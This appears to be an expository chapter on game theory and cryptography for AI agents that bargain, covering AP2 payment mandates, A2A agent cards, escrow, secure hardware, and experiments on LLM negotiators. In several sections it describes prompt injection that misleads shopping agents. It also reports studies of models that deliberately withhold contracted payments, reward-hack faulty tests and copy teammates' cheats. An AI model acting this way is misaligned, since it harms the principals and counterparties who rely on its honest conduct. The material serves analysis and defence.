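*New RSA factoring challenge solved* describes implementation flaws, rather than advances in factoring, as the weakest link in RSA. Suppose a program is meant to choose a 128-bit key at random, but instead derives it from the second of the day when it starts. Only 86,400 keys are then possible, and any laptop can try them all. This attack doesn't break the underlying mathematics, and a longer key would not prevent it, because there would still be only 86,400 possible keys.

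The equilibrium theorems do not cover faulty software, because they assume that the players run the protocol described in the security proof. The analyst has to estimate this risk separately, and it will usually be much larger than the risk of a guessed key. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the software contains a flaw the other side can find and use, that side's expected gain on a $1 million contract is $1,000, compared with $3 × 10⁻³³ from one guess at a 128-bit key. An attacker who steals a key also doesn't need to break the cryptography.

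### When to ignore a rare gain

If the code is sound and attacks on the scheme are well studied, we can check whether the scheme is strong enough by adding up bits. At $2 × 10⁻¹⁷ per step, a $1 million contract needs about 75 bits for a search to cost more than it gains. Every thousandfold increase in the stake adds ten bits. The requirement rises to 95 bits if one key protects a million such contracts, and to 105 if the price of computing also halves ten times while the contracts still matter. An 80-bit scheme falls 25 bits short of that. A 128-bit scheme leaves 23 bits for losses in the security proof and for better attacks, so the players can ignore the gain from breaking it.

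The stake in this calculation is what the information or the forgery is worth to the attacker, which may be more than the contract is worth. A competitor who would pay $50 million to learn a supplier's prices has reason to attack an 80-bit key, even if the key protects a contract worth only $1 million.

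## Checking what an AI agent's signature or encrypted message binds

An ideal game usually treats a player and the player's signature as one thing. But when an AI agent bargains, the person or firm that will pay, called the *principal*, instructs the agent, and the agent or the software around it signs with a key. The signature may then commit the principal to a contract the principal never wanted, even though nobody has broken the signature scheme.

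### Signed permission to spend

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 so that agents could buy things for their users. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes version 0.2, which relies on *mandates*, signed statements of what an agent may do. A user who will be away when the agent buys something signs an *open* mandate that sets limits. The agent later signs a *closed* mandate for one particular purchase. The documentation's example works like this:

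1. The agent drafts the limits: one pair of gold trainers in women's size 9, from one merchant, for at most $200, within an hour.
2. A *trusted surface*, a program that contains no language model, shows the user these limits and signs them once she approves. The signed text includes the agent's public key.
3. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs it at a price of $199.
4. The agent signs the closed mandates for that basket with its own key. Each includes a hash of the open mandate behind it.
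5. The merchant checks the items, and the payment companies check the amount and the payee. Ordinary code must do this checking, even if a language model handles the rest.

The perfect device here is a voucher that only one agent can use, once and within its limits. AP2 enforces the limits better than it enforces single use. It forbids an agent from closing the same open mandate again unless the first attempt has failed, but it permits payment companies to reject a second attempt without requiring them to. If the ideal game lets a buyer accept only one offer, the analyst has to check whether the payment company enforces this.

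The $200 limit is also the most the buyer would pay, which bargaining models usually treat as secret. AP2 puts the limit in the payment mandate, which goes to the payment companies rather than the merchant. But a merchant may act as its own payment processor, and could then discover the limit while checking the payment. If the agent had agreed on a price of $150, the merchant could decline the sale and quote a higher price. The ideal game, which treats the limit as secret, would then have the wrong information sets.

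AP2 also contains a cryptographic commitment. The payment companies receive a hash of the basket, which fixes its contents. As in the cube scheme, the hash hides the contents only if the hashed text includes fresh randomness, because otherwise anyone could hash every plausible basket and compare the results. AP2 therefore requires that either the merchant's signature, which is part of the hashed text, contain randomness or the merchant add a random value. The signatures in the documentation's examples use a 256-bit elliptic curve, the kind that Valsorda suspects of being weak.

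### Signed descriptions of agents

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) carries messages between agents that may belong to competing owners. It reached version 1.0 in March 2026, according to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*. Each agent publishes a card with its name, its skills and the address where it accepts messages. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) notes that version 1.0 uses signed cards to stop one agent from posing as another.

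The perfect device would be a registry that reliably shows everyone which key belongs to which agent. A signed card is weaker, partly because the signature is optional, according to specification.website. To check a signature, the verifier puts the card into a standard form and fetches the key from an address given with the signature, according to a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation. A successful check therefore shows that whoever controls that address signed the card. The verifier still needs some other reason to believe that the address belongs to, say, a particular steel supplier.

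The signature also covers only the card, so it does not authenticate the offers the agent sends later or show that the agent has the skills it lists. Albayaydh and Zhao stress that A2A specifies how agents find each other and exchange messages, but leaves open whether a negotiation is efficient or resists manipulation. In game terms, an unsigned "I accept" sent through A2A is closer to conversation before the game than to a binding move.

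### Escrow that pays on approval

Smart contracts can hold deposits, as in the protocol described earlier. Agents that hire other agents can also use an *escrow*, which holds the payment until an evaluator approves the work.

An ideal game in which the contract "pays if the work is good" assumes too much, because the approval may be poor evidence of the work's quality. In an October 2026 survey, Sun and colleagues examined 12 systems and standards for agent commerce. None fully guaranteed that only satisfactory work would pass. Seven offered some protection under extra conditions, and five offered none. AP2, one of those five, authorises payments without establishing that the work meets the agreed terms.

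The survey also tested ERC-8183, a draft escrow standard for the Ethereum blockchain, with tasks whose results a program can check:

| Who approves the work | Faulty work paid | Correct work paid |
|---|---|---|
| An evaluator, at its own discretion | 12 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| An automatic check that only the evaluator can start | 0 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| An automatic check that the provider can also start | 0 of 12 | 16 of 16 |

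Sun and colleagues built these cases to expose weaknesses, so the counts don't measure how often escrows fail in practice. They do show that, in the second version, the evaluator can no longer approve faulty work but can still deprive the provider of payment by doing nothing. The ideal game needs to include doing nothing as one of the evaluator's moves.

Evaluators who judge less clear-cut work may take bribes. Bribery is unprofitable if each evaluator's bond exceeds g/(tq), where g is the attacker's gain from a false approval, t is the number of approvals the contract requires, and q is the probability that a false approver loses the bond. For a gain of $12,000, three approvals and q = 1/2, each bond has to exceed $8,000. Making q high is difficult because it can be impossible to prove that an evaluator was wrong about subjective work.

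Adding evaluators helps less if they make the same mistakes. In another of the survey's experiments, a language model approved 19 of 72 answers that human raters had scored as poor. Requiring a second model's approval reduced this to 17, but only because the second model failed to return a usable vote on the other two.

### What binding promises could achieve

If commitments worked perfectly, agents could reach agreements that players without them cannot. In the game of chicken described earlier, no mediator whose advice players are free to ignore can give both players more than 5.25. Now suppose each player can hand in a device with the instruction "swerve if the other player has handed in this same device, and otherwise dare". If both do so, each gets 6. If only one does, the other faces an opponent who dares, and gets at most 2.

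Kalai and co-authors proved a general version in *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010). In any two-player game, suitable conditional commitments can support every feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player at least as much as the opponent cannot prevent them from getting. These pairs include fair outcomes but also unequal ones, such as 7 for one player and 2 for the other in chicken, so the agents still have to bargain over which commitment devices to use.

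For software, one way to build such a device is to let each program read the other's code. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) traces this idea to Moshe Tennenholtz, who showed in 2004 that it can make cooperation an equilibrium even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. This works only if each player runs the code that the other reads. Otherwise, an owner can sign one program, run another, and benefit from a promise they don't keep.

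DiGiovanni and Clifton extend the theory to private information in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*. In their model, a player's device can reveal a fact on the condition that the other player's device will use it in an agreed way. For example, a seller's agent might reveal its true costs only to a program that will then split the gain evenly. The paper's folk theorem gives conditions under which the players reach an efficient outcome without a mediator.

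Blockchains already run commitment devices that handle large sums, with mixed results. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Xinyuan Sun and co-authors, 2023) uses them to warn researchers about strategic behaviour by the devices' operators. For example, those who order a blockchain's transactions can often see pending ones and profit by inserting their own first.

### Selling an invention inside secure hardware

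An inventor must reveal an idea before anyone will pay for it, but a buyer who has seen the idea no longer needs to pay. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem decades ago. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes to solve it with a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a protected area of a chip designed so that even the computer's owner cannot read its contents.

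Suppose an invention is worth $1 million with the buyer's investment, and the seller can earn 40% of that alone. Without secure hardware, the payoffs are:

| | Seller | Buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Seller reveals nothing | $400,000 | $0 |
| Seller reveals everything, buyer pays $700,000 | $700,000 | $300,000 |
| Seller reveals everything, buyer takes it | $0 | $1,000,000 |

Once the seller has revealed everything, the buyer does best by taking the invention. The seller can predict this and reveals nothing, so the two miss a deal that would benefit both.

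With secure hardware, the game changes:

1. The seller gives the invention to her agent inside the TEE, and the buyer gives his agent a budget.
2. The seller's agent shows the invention to the buyer's agent, and they negotiate a price.
3. If both accept, the TEE releases the invention to the buyer and the money to the seller.
4. If either refuses, the TEE deletes everything.

The buyer can no longer take the invention without paying. Stephenson and colleagues assume that the agents split the gain from the deal evenly. A deal adds $600,000 to what the seller could earn alone, so each side gains $300,000 and the price is $700,000. In general, if the invention is worth ω and the seller can earn the fraction α alone, the price is (1 + α)ω/2.

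The device behind this result does more than an envelope, because it runs exactly the agreed programs, reveals only the agreed output, and deletes the rest. It also issues an *attestation*, a certificate from the chip identifying the program that is running. Even a perfect device doesn't show that the program is sensible or prevent a failed negotiation from revealing information. Stephenson and colleagues note that merely knowing someone has solved a problem can be valuable. In their example, news of the Manhattan Project's working nuclear chain reaction would have steered rival programmes away from dead ends.

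Pure cryptography could avoid the reliance on a chip. With a zero-knowledge proof, the seller could prove selected properties of the invention without revealing it, but the buyer would have to know which properties to ask about. In one of the paper's examples, a buyer who wants a forklift ends up with an elephant after receiving proof that the product can lift 10,000 pounds on little fuel.

### When the hardware leaks

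Real chips do not match the ideal device. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) lists published attacks that recover secrets from protected areas through memory timing, speculative execution, and memory access patterns. An attacker who obtains a chip's attestation key could also certify a program that the chip isn't running. All of these attacks can succeed even if the encryption is sound.

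Stephenson and colleagues respond by splitting the secret among TEEs from different providers, so that k of them have to collude to recover it. Suppose each provider's breach comes to light with probability p, independently of the others, one discovery exposes the whole group, and each member then pays a penalty C. The group escapes with probability (1 − p)^k. Collusion doesn't pay as long as the invention is worth no more than

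Φ = k × C × (1 − (1 − p)^k) / (1 − p)^k.

An inequality beside this formula in the paper uses p^k as the chance of punishment, which would mean that the group is punished only if every member's breach is discovered. The formula for Φ matches the more natural assumption.

| Chance p of discovering a breach | Limit with one provider | Limit with three providers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $100,000 | $2.1 million |
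| 10% | $11,000 | $112,000 |
| 0% | $0 | $0 |

The table uses a penalty of $100,000. Three providers can protect the $1 million invention if half of all breaches are discovered, but not if only a tenth are. If an attack leaves no trace, the limit is zero no matter how many providers take part. It also matters whether the breaches are independent, because three providers that use the same model of chip may share a flaw.

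If the invention is worth more than Φ, the seller can reveal part of it. If Φ is $600,000, she would sell that part for $420,000 and earn $160,000 from the rest on her own. Her total of $580,000 is more than the $400,000 she gets without the hardware.

This guarantee therefore depends on prices and penalties, like the results on Bitcoin miners described earlier. If the machine is in the buyer's data centre, assuming that it resists tampering also means making an assumption about the buyer, who is a player in the game.

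### Forgetting as a commitment

Schlegel and Sun study a broader use of such hardware, in which a player can prove to others that it will forget something. In one of their examples, a shop meets the same customer on two days. The customer values the product at the same amount on both days, and that amount is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

If the shop remembers the customer, it charges 0.3 on the first day. It then charges 0.6 if the customer bought and 0.3 if not. Customers foresee the increase, so only those with a valuation of at least 0.6 buy on the first day. They make up 40% of customers and each pay 0.9 in total. Another 30% wait and each pay 0.3. The shop earns 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.45 per customer on average.

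If the shop provably forgets, customers have no reason to hold back. The shop charges 0.5 each day, half of the customers buy both times, and the shop earns 0.5. It gains at the customers' expense, since their average surplus falls from 0.325 to 0.25.

The result requires every copy of the information to disappear. Under AP2, copies may remain because merchants and payment companies can keep signed mandates and receipts as evidence for disputes. An agent that deletes its memory of a sale inside a TEE can look the sale up again if its owner has the receipt. The analyst should treat the shop as forgetful only if the device also covers its payment records.

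### Agents that cannot tell where they are running

The invention game assumes that the seller's agent reveals everything when the hardware is secure. But a language model computes its answers the same way on any machine, so whether the hardware is secure can affect those answers only through the text the model is given.

Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested ten models as sellers' agents in 2,000 simulated exchanges. A judge model scored each agent's reply to a buyer's enquiry from 0 (nothing revealed) to 1 (everything revealed). The average scores were:

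| What the agent was told | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| No secure hardware | 0.303 |
| Secure hardware, without evidence | 0.445 |
| Secure hardware, attestation passes | 0.468 |
| Secure hardware, attestation fails | 0.091 |

A bare claim of security raised disclosure by almost half, although a dishonest host could make the same claim. The passing attestation added little on average because some models disclosed more and others less. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure rose from 0.237 to 0.640, while GPT-4o's fell by 0.531. Only the failed attestation had a consistent effect, with all ten models disclosing less.

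The experiment used no real secure hardware and scored only one reply per exchange, so a low score may reflect ordinary caution at the start of a negotiation. It also treats disclosure as a sign that the agent believes the environment is secure. Even so, the results are a reason not to rely on the model to check the attestation. Ordinary code can verify the attestation and withhold the invention from the agent unless it is valid. This protects the secret from a false claim that the environment is secure, but it can't make a suspicious agent reveal enough to reach a deal.

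### Valid signatures on unwanted contracts

A negotiating agent has to read what the other side writes, and that text can contain instructions meant to mislead it, an attack called *prompt injection*. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), a security test of AP2, explains that agents treat retrieved text, users' requests and other agents' messages as parts of one context. Planted instructions can therefore influence product rankings, calls to other software and access to credentials. Sun and colleagues report that prompt injection changed product rankings in a prototype shopping agent that uses AP2.

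AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent such attacks and treats every agent as a potential attacker. The protocol therefore limits the damage. A misled agent with the mandate for trainers can still spend no more than $200, and only on the approved pair at the approved shop. The approval is the weak point because the agent drafts the limits. If it has already read a misleading text, the user has to notice any limits that are too generous.

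These attacks matter for the equilibrium because their chance of success doesn't depend on the length of the key. Suppose a buyer's agent may pay up to $100 and would normally settle at $80. If planted text gets it to pay the full $100 in 5% of attempts, the seller gains an average of 0.05 × $20 = $1 per attempt. This gain is the same for every κ, so it never becomes negligible, and the analyst can't ignore it under either computational Nash equilibrium or pseudo-Nash equilibrium. The analyst has to include the attempt as a move in the ideal game. Lowering the limit to $85 would reduce the gain to 25 cents, but the agent would miss every good deal between $85 and $100.

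Persuasion can have a similar effect without any hidden instructions. Sun and colleagues consider a second-price auction in which the seller's description inflates every agent's bid by the same amount. If two bidders value an item at $100 and $98 and the text adds $5 to both bids, the bidder with the higher value still wins but pays $103, losing $3. Truthful bidding remains the best strategy, but the agents aren't following it, and their signatures on the inflated bids are valid.

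Stephenson and colleagues also allow for agents that make mistakes in the invention game, and find that a cap on the buyer's budget lets the arrangement tolerate larger errors. The payment errors in their model are random and average zero, whereas a seller who manipulates the buyer's agent will push every error in the same direction. The cap still limits the loss from one purchase, but the buyer can no longer count on underpayments to offset overpayments.

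### Copied keys and replaced models

AP2 puts the agent's public key into each open mandate so that only that agent can close it, but anyone who has the matching private key can do so, including a thief or a second instance of the same agent. Two instances that share a key might accept different offers at the same time without knowing about each other. AP2 recommends mandates that expire as soon as the task allows, which limits how long a stolen key is useful. The tests by Sun and colleagues don't measure this risk because they assume that keys are stored safely.

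The damage from a stolen key also depends on whose key signs the user's approval. In one version of AP2, each user has a credential, so stealing one lets a thief impersonate only that user. In the other, the company that provides the agent signs for all its users, so its key is worth far more to an attacker, like the single key that signed a million contracts in the earlier example. AP2 therefore requires the provider to keep this key where the agent can't access it.

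A signature doesn't identify the model behind the key either. A supplier's agent could build a reputation for keeping its word, and its owner could then replace the model or rewrite its instructions without changing the key. This hardly matters for a contract with a fixed price and delivery date, because the signed terms bind the owner whatever program produced them. But it matters a great deal for a promise about future behaviour, such as "my agent will match any concession yours makes". Such a promise needs an attestation that covers the model, its instructions and any memory or tools it uses, and that remains valid until the agent has kept the promise.

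The remedies depend on what has failed:

| Failure | Would stronger cryptography help? | How to include it in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Someone forges a signature or decrypts a message | Yes | Compare the expected gain with the cost of the attack |
| A text misleads the agent | No | Let the other side try for any contract within the mandate's limits |
| Someone copies the key | No | Add a player who can sign until the key or mandate expires |
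| The owner replaces the model | No | Let the owner choose a new program after the promise |
| Secure hardware leaks | Rarely | Weigh the value of the secret against the likely penalty |

The payoffs after an unwanted contract depend on who bears the loss. AP2 preserves evidence of what the user approved and what the agent signed, but leaves others to resolve disputes. Misleading a buyer's agent may earn the seller nothing if the law or the payment company lets the buyer cancel, but it may be profitable if the signature is final, because the seller then keeps the money.

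## Checking whether AI agents play the predicted equilibrium

A transfer theorem shows that players already in an equilibrium can't gain noticeably by leaving it. It doesn't show that players will reach that equilibrium, and many games have several. In the prisoner's dilemma in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting is better whatever the other player does, so in the only equilibrium both defect and each gets 1.

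Now suppose the players can sign a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other 2. Against a cooperator, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 3 − 2 = 1. Against a defector, cooperating earns 0 + 2 = 2 and defecting earns 1, because the two payments cancel out. Cooperating is therefore best whatever the other player does. Tewolde and colleagues prove that contracts can support, in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, any outcome that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the original game. But both players rejecting the contract and defecting is also an equilibrium, because the contract takes effect only if both sign. Only experiments can show whether AI agents will sign and cooperate or reject the contract and defect.

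### Four experiments on agreements

Four studies from 2026 are relevant to whether AI agents play the predicted equilibrium. Tewolde and colleagues had language models propose contracts, vote on them, and play under the winning proposal. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues) used a board game in which each player may need coloured chips that the other holds. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues) had models negotiate catering contracts, and separately tested how models carry out such contracts over 11 simulated weeks. Albayaydh and Zhao ran a bargaining game and a sealed-bid auction with message formats designed for A2A.

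| Study | Models | Runs | What enforced the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tewolde and colleagues | Six, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash | Four games, three runs per combination of models | The rules of the simulation |
| Wyse and colleagues | Six, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, each playing a copy of itself | 80 boards, one run per board and contract type (five for GPT-4.1) | A trusted program, in one version guided by a language model as judge |
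| Sajja and colleagues | Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol | 162 negotiations and 4,860 games of carrying out a contract | Nothing |
| Albayaydh and Zhao | Two small Llama models | 30 per condition | A program that checked messages before delivery |

None of these studies tests real cryptography. Albayaydh and Zhao come closest, because their auction format requires each bidder to send a hash of the bid and open it later. But the bidder sends the bid in the same message as the hash, and only the checking program keeps the bid from the other bidders. The hash could stop a bidder from changing the bid, but it doesn't hide the bid from the auctioneer. They report no attempt to break a hash or withhold an opening. The evidence therefore shows how agents play with trusted enforcement or none, but not what they would do with a commitment they could attack.

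### Accepting profitable contracts

Tewolde and colleagues score results on a scale from 0%, where everyone defects, to 100%, where everyone cooperates. The models averaged 7% without contracts or other help, 80% with contracts, and 70% with a *mediator*, which here is a program that follows a public plan and plays for anyone who delegates to it. In theory, both contracts and mediators could reach 100%. When the researchers simulated a population whose users gradually switch to the better-scoring models, both came very close to 100%, while the score without help fell to 2%.

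Part of the shortfall came from badly designed proposed contracts. In the trust game, the first player decides whether to invest and the second decides whether to share the returns. Claude Sonnet 4.5's contracts made cooperation an equilibrium 83% of the time, compared with 50% to 67% for the other models.

In the board game of Wyse and colleagues, a player pays one chip of the matching colour per step, and earns 20 points for reaching the goal plus 5 for each chip left. Before the first move, the agents could agree on a contract listing tiles where one would pay for the other, and a program then made the payments. The agents accepted contracts 86% of the time, averaged over contract types. The program-enforced contracts raised the average joint score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished 79% of the time with a contract and 61% without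 one.

When a language model judged from the negotiation transcript which payments were due, both players finished only 46% of the time, which was worse than with no contract. These natural-language contracts covered about as many tiles as the others, and agents usually needed further trades with either kind. But agents with a natural-language contract proposed about half as many trades, often arguing that the contract was enough.

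On other boards, one player could finish alone with 70 points while the other needed help. If the weaker player trades two chips for the one it needs, the stronger player gets 75 points and the weaker gets 65 instead of 0. Without contracts, no model reached a result better for both players on any of these 40 boards. With program-enforced contracts, the weaker player's average score rose by 68%, but the stronger player's did not change significantly. Game theorists would expect the stronger player to demand a share of the gain.

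Agents also sign contracts they should refuse. In the catering study, 159 of the 162 negotiations ended in agreement, but 15.1% of the contracts left at least one side no better off. These contracts were concentrated in settings where ingredient prices, spoilage and delivery losses varied most. In one such setting, only three of the nine pairings of models agreed on contracts that benefited both sides on average. A simple program that starts with a high demand and gradually concedes did better. Without extra prompting, the models also left out clauses for bad luck, such as permission to make up a shortfall the following week.

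### Keeping promises that nothing enforces

The catering contracts alternate payments and deliveries and end with a payment. A purely selfish customer would withhold the last payment, so a caterer who foresaw this would skip the last delivery, and by backward induction nobody would trade. The models instead met most of their obligations when playing against a program that fulfilled the contract as long as they did, but they broke the contract at least once in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role.

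GPT-5.6-Sol was at the top of this range as a customer. It typically paid until all the food had arrived, then withheld the final payment. It earned 366 on average, compared with 344 for a program that complied. An analysis of the models' written reasoning, assisted by a language model, classed 94% of the customers' breaches as deliberate. Holding the last payment in escrow might prevent such breaches, but using longer keys would not.

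Telling the models not to break the contract first, or telling them that the parties would trade again, reduced breaches to between 2.8% and 13.1% of games. The other party normally cannot see an agent's instructions, so it cannot tell whether the agent was told either of these things.

Wyse and colleagues found even larger differences between models. When agents merely promised to pay for each other's steps, they failed to pay 32% of the time on average, ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. Some of these failures may have been involuntary, because an agent that had run out of chips could not pay.

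### Overpaying and bidding untruthfully

Contracts can produce cooperation but divide the gains very unevenly. Tewolde and colleagues found that, on their scale, Gemini 3 Flash without extended reasoning earned 114% under contracts, more than it would get if everyone cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they describe as sometimes "overly nice", earned 56%.

In the auction of Albayaydh and Zhao, three agents valued an item at amounts such as 40, 65 and 90, and the winner paid the second-highest bid, so truthful bidding was optimal. With both Llama 4 Scout and Llama 3.1 8B, the agent with the highest value won all 30 auctions. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was exactly 90 every time, but Llama 3.1 8B's was truthful only once and ranged from 75 to 100. Because the next-highest value was 65, these errors were harmless, and checking only who won would have missed them. Against a rival who bid 95,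 a bid of 100 would have won the item at a loss of 5.

The bargaining game had two goods, each worth twice as much to one agent as to the other. Giving each agent the good it values more produces a total value of 400, and splitting both goods evenly produces 300, or 75% of the maximum. The models averaged 68% to 84% of the maximum, so they did little better than an even split, and they did slightly worse without a fixed message format.

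### Finding loopholes

None of the four studies measures how often agents exploit flaws in a contract's wording or checks. The closest evidence comes from programming. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents coding problems with a faulty test that correct code could not pass, and forbade them to write code that merely satisfied the test. Of the agents working alone, 7% did so anyway. Adding one sentence that said code passing the visible tests would be accepted raised the rate to 44% (30 of 68).

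That sentence resembles the rule in an escrow that pays whenever an automatic check succeeds. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) describes a similar result by Gallego, whose agents exploited the definitions of social measures without improving anyone's welfare. It is reasonable to expect the same behaviour from agents in escrow contracts, but these experiments don't test that.

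### Would an agent notice a rare gain?

Computational Nash equilibrium allows negligible gains from deviating, and pseudo-Nash equilibrium allows gains too rare to affect the average of many plays. Whether an agent ignores such gains may depend on how it learns about them. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) asked 20 language models to choose between gambles, repeating each question ten times. The models saw either the exact odds, such as a 70% chance of $100, or only a list of 20 or 100 past results.

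The leading reasoning models' choices correlated at 0.86 or higher with those of a player who maximises expected payoff. For conversational models, the correlation was below 0.5. All the leading models' choices became less like this player's when the models were given past results instead of odds, and the change was much larger for the conversational models. Comparisons between versions of the same open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning causes the difference between reasoning and conversational models.

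No experiment here uses probabilities as small as 2⁻⁴⁰, so any conclusion about cryptographic gains is an extrapolation. A list of 100 results has only about a 10% chance of including an event that happens once in 1,000 plays, and would almost never include a successful guess at a 40-bit key. An agent that learns only from its past deals would therefore overlook such a gain, as players in a pseudo-Nash equilibrium are assumed to do. But a reasoning model that reads the odds and the prize may multiply them and prefer a lottery that pays 2^(2κ) with probability 2^−κ to a certain payment of 1.

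By contrast, *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that in a gambling task, every model tested treated unlikely events as less likely than they were, and more strongly than human players did. An agent with this tendency would undervalue a rare gain even if it knew the odds.

Training on expected reward could teach an agent either to ignore unlikely attacks or to attempt them. Suppose a developer trains a negotiating agent on a million simulated deals and rewards it for profit. If the agent tries an attack that succeeds with probability 2⁻⁴⁰ in every deal, the attack has about a one in a million chance of working even once. Training therefore gives the agent no reason to try it, and discourages it if each attempt reduces profit. An attack that succeeds with probability 2⁻²⁰ will probably work at least once. If the prize is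 enormous and the developer doesn't cap rewards, that one success could influence the agent more than all the other deals combined.

But an agent can also find an attack by reasoning, even if it never profited from that attack in training. Coding agents have already helped adapt factoring software to new hardware. An agent that recognises a 40-bit key can try every key, which turns a rare gain into a near-certain one. No study covered here has compared agents with different training in a game with real commitments.

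Hadfield and Koh argue that even if AI agents are optimisers, nobody can be sure what they optimise, because developers adjust a model in several ways after its initial training. They also warn that findings about one generation of models may not hold for the next.

### When the players are copies of one model

The Nash condition lets one player change strategy while the others keep to theirs. This is doubtful when the players are copies of one model, because whatever leads one copy to deviate may lead the others to do the same. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, propose an equilibrium concept for this case. Suppose both players in a symmetric game use the strategy s. If one considers switching to s′, it expects the other to switch too with probability b. The pair is a *b-similarity equilibrium* if

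u(s, s) ≥ b × u(s′, s′) + (1 − b) × u(s′, s)

for every s′, where u is the payoff of the player who considers switching. With b = 0, this is the ordinary Nash condition. With b = 1, the players must use whichever shared strategy is best for both.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, two cooperators get 2 each. A player who switches to defecting expects b × 1 + (1 − b) × 3 = 3 − 2b, so cooperation is stable if b is at least 1/2. Two defectors get 1 each, and a player who switches to cooperating expects 2b, so defection is unstable if b is above 1/2. Mutual defection, which is an equilibrium between independent players, can therefore fail to be one between copies. The players here treat their own choice as evidence about the other's, although it does not cause it. Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that this reasoning is controversial.

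Many models do reason this way. Kundu and colleagues told nine models how similar they were to the other player, as a percentage, and sampled every decision ten times. When the prompt did not mention similarity, all but the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When the prompt gave a similarity score, six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at a score of 80%, where it did so 70% of the time, and it never cooperated at higher scores.

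Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated even when the prompt said that the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or dice rolls. A dishonest player could therefore announce a high score to such a model and then defect.

Copies of the same model also have trouble choosing independently at random. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models and a group of people to name things such as a letter or a city. When they rewarded matching answers, two copies of the same model agreed 72% of the time and two people 31%. When they rewarded different answers, copies still agreed 27% of the time and people only 4%. Raising the randomness setting reduced agreement, but the models remained worse than people at avoiding each other's answers. Telling a model that it faced a copy of itself had little effect.

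This matters for the envelope game, where both players are supposed to flip fair coins. If two copies chose their own bits and matched 60% of the time, player 2 would gain 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per game on average without attacking the commitment. Having ordinary code draw the bits and the random digits that hide them fixes this.

Deviations can also spread from one agent to another. In Vaid's main experiments, 94% of agents cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of agents who saw one still copied it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Across 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, the results varied by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. These were programming tasks, so the results apply to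 bargaining only by analogy, but a public blockchain would also let agents see which tricks had worked.

Hadfield and Koh point out that market prices reflect what people want only if their AI agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero. The transfer theorem of Psomas and colleagues needs a similar assumption because it covers only one player deviating at a time. Copies of the same model can deviate together without communicating, so blocking hidden messages, the usual defence against collusion, doesn't prevent this. If three of five bidders run the same model, both the equilibrium proof and the security proof should hold when those three deviate at once.

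## A full check of one bargain between two AI agents

A buyer and a seller want to trade one item, and neither knows what it is worth to the other. In *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983) analysed a procedure in which both submit sealed offers. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint of the two offers, and otherwise they don't trade. Language models played a version of this game with three buyers and three sellers in *Who Should Know What?* (2026).

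Suppose the item is a used machine. The buyer's value v and the seller's cost c are independent, and each is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100,000. The formulas are simpler if 1 stands for $100,000.

### The equilibrium with sealed envelopes

Assume that the seller's ask rises in a straight line with her cost, so the buyer faces asks spread evenly over a range of width w that starts at L. If he bids b, they trade with probability (b − L)/w. The asks that lead to a trade average (b + L)/2, and the price is halfway between the ask and b, so he pays (3b + L)/4 on average. His expected gain is

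(b − L)/w × (v − (3b + L)/4).

Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives b = 2v/3 + L/3. By the same argument, a seller who faces bids of up to H does best by asking 2c/3 + H/3. The lowest ask comes from a seller with cost 0, so L = H/3. The highest bid comes from a buyer with value 1, so H = 2/3 + L/3. The solution is L = 1/4 and H = 3/4, which gives

bid = 2v/3 + 1/12 and ask = 2c/3 + 1/4.

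A buyer who values the machine at $70,000 therefore bids $55,000, and a seller with a cost of $30,000 asks $45,000. They trade at $50,000, and each gains $20,000.

The formula needs a correction for sellers with costs above 3/4. A seller with cost 1 would ask 11/12, less than the machine is worth to her. This does no harm while no bid exceeds 3/4, but a buyer who could see the ask would take it. Sellers with costs above 3/4 should therefore ask their cost, and buyers with values below 1/4 should bid their value. Buyers still have no reason to bid above 3/4. Raising a bid from 3/4 by a small amount x adds at most x/4 to the buyer's expected profit through extra trades, and subtracts at least 3x/8 through higher prices.

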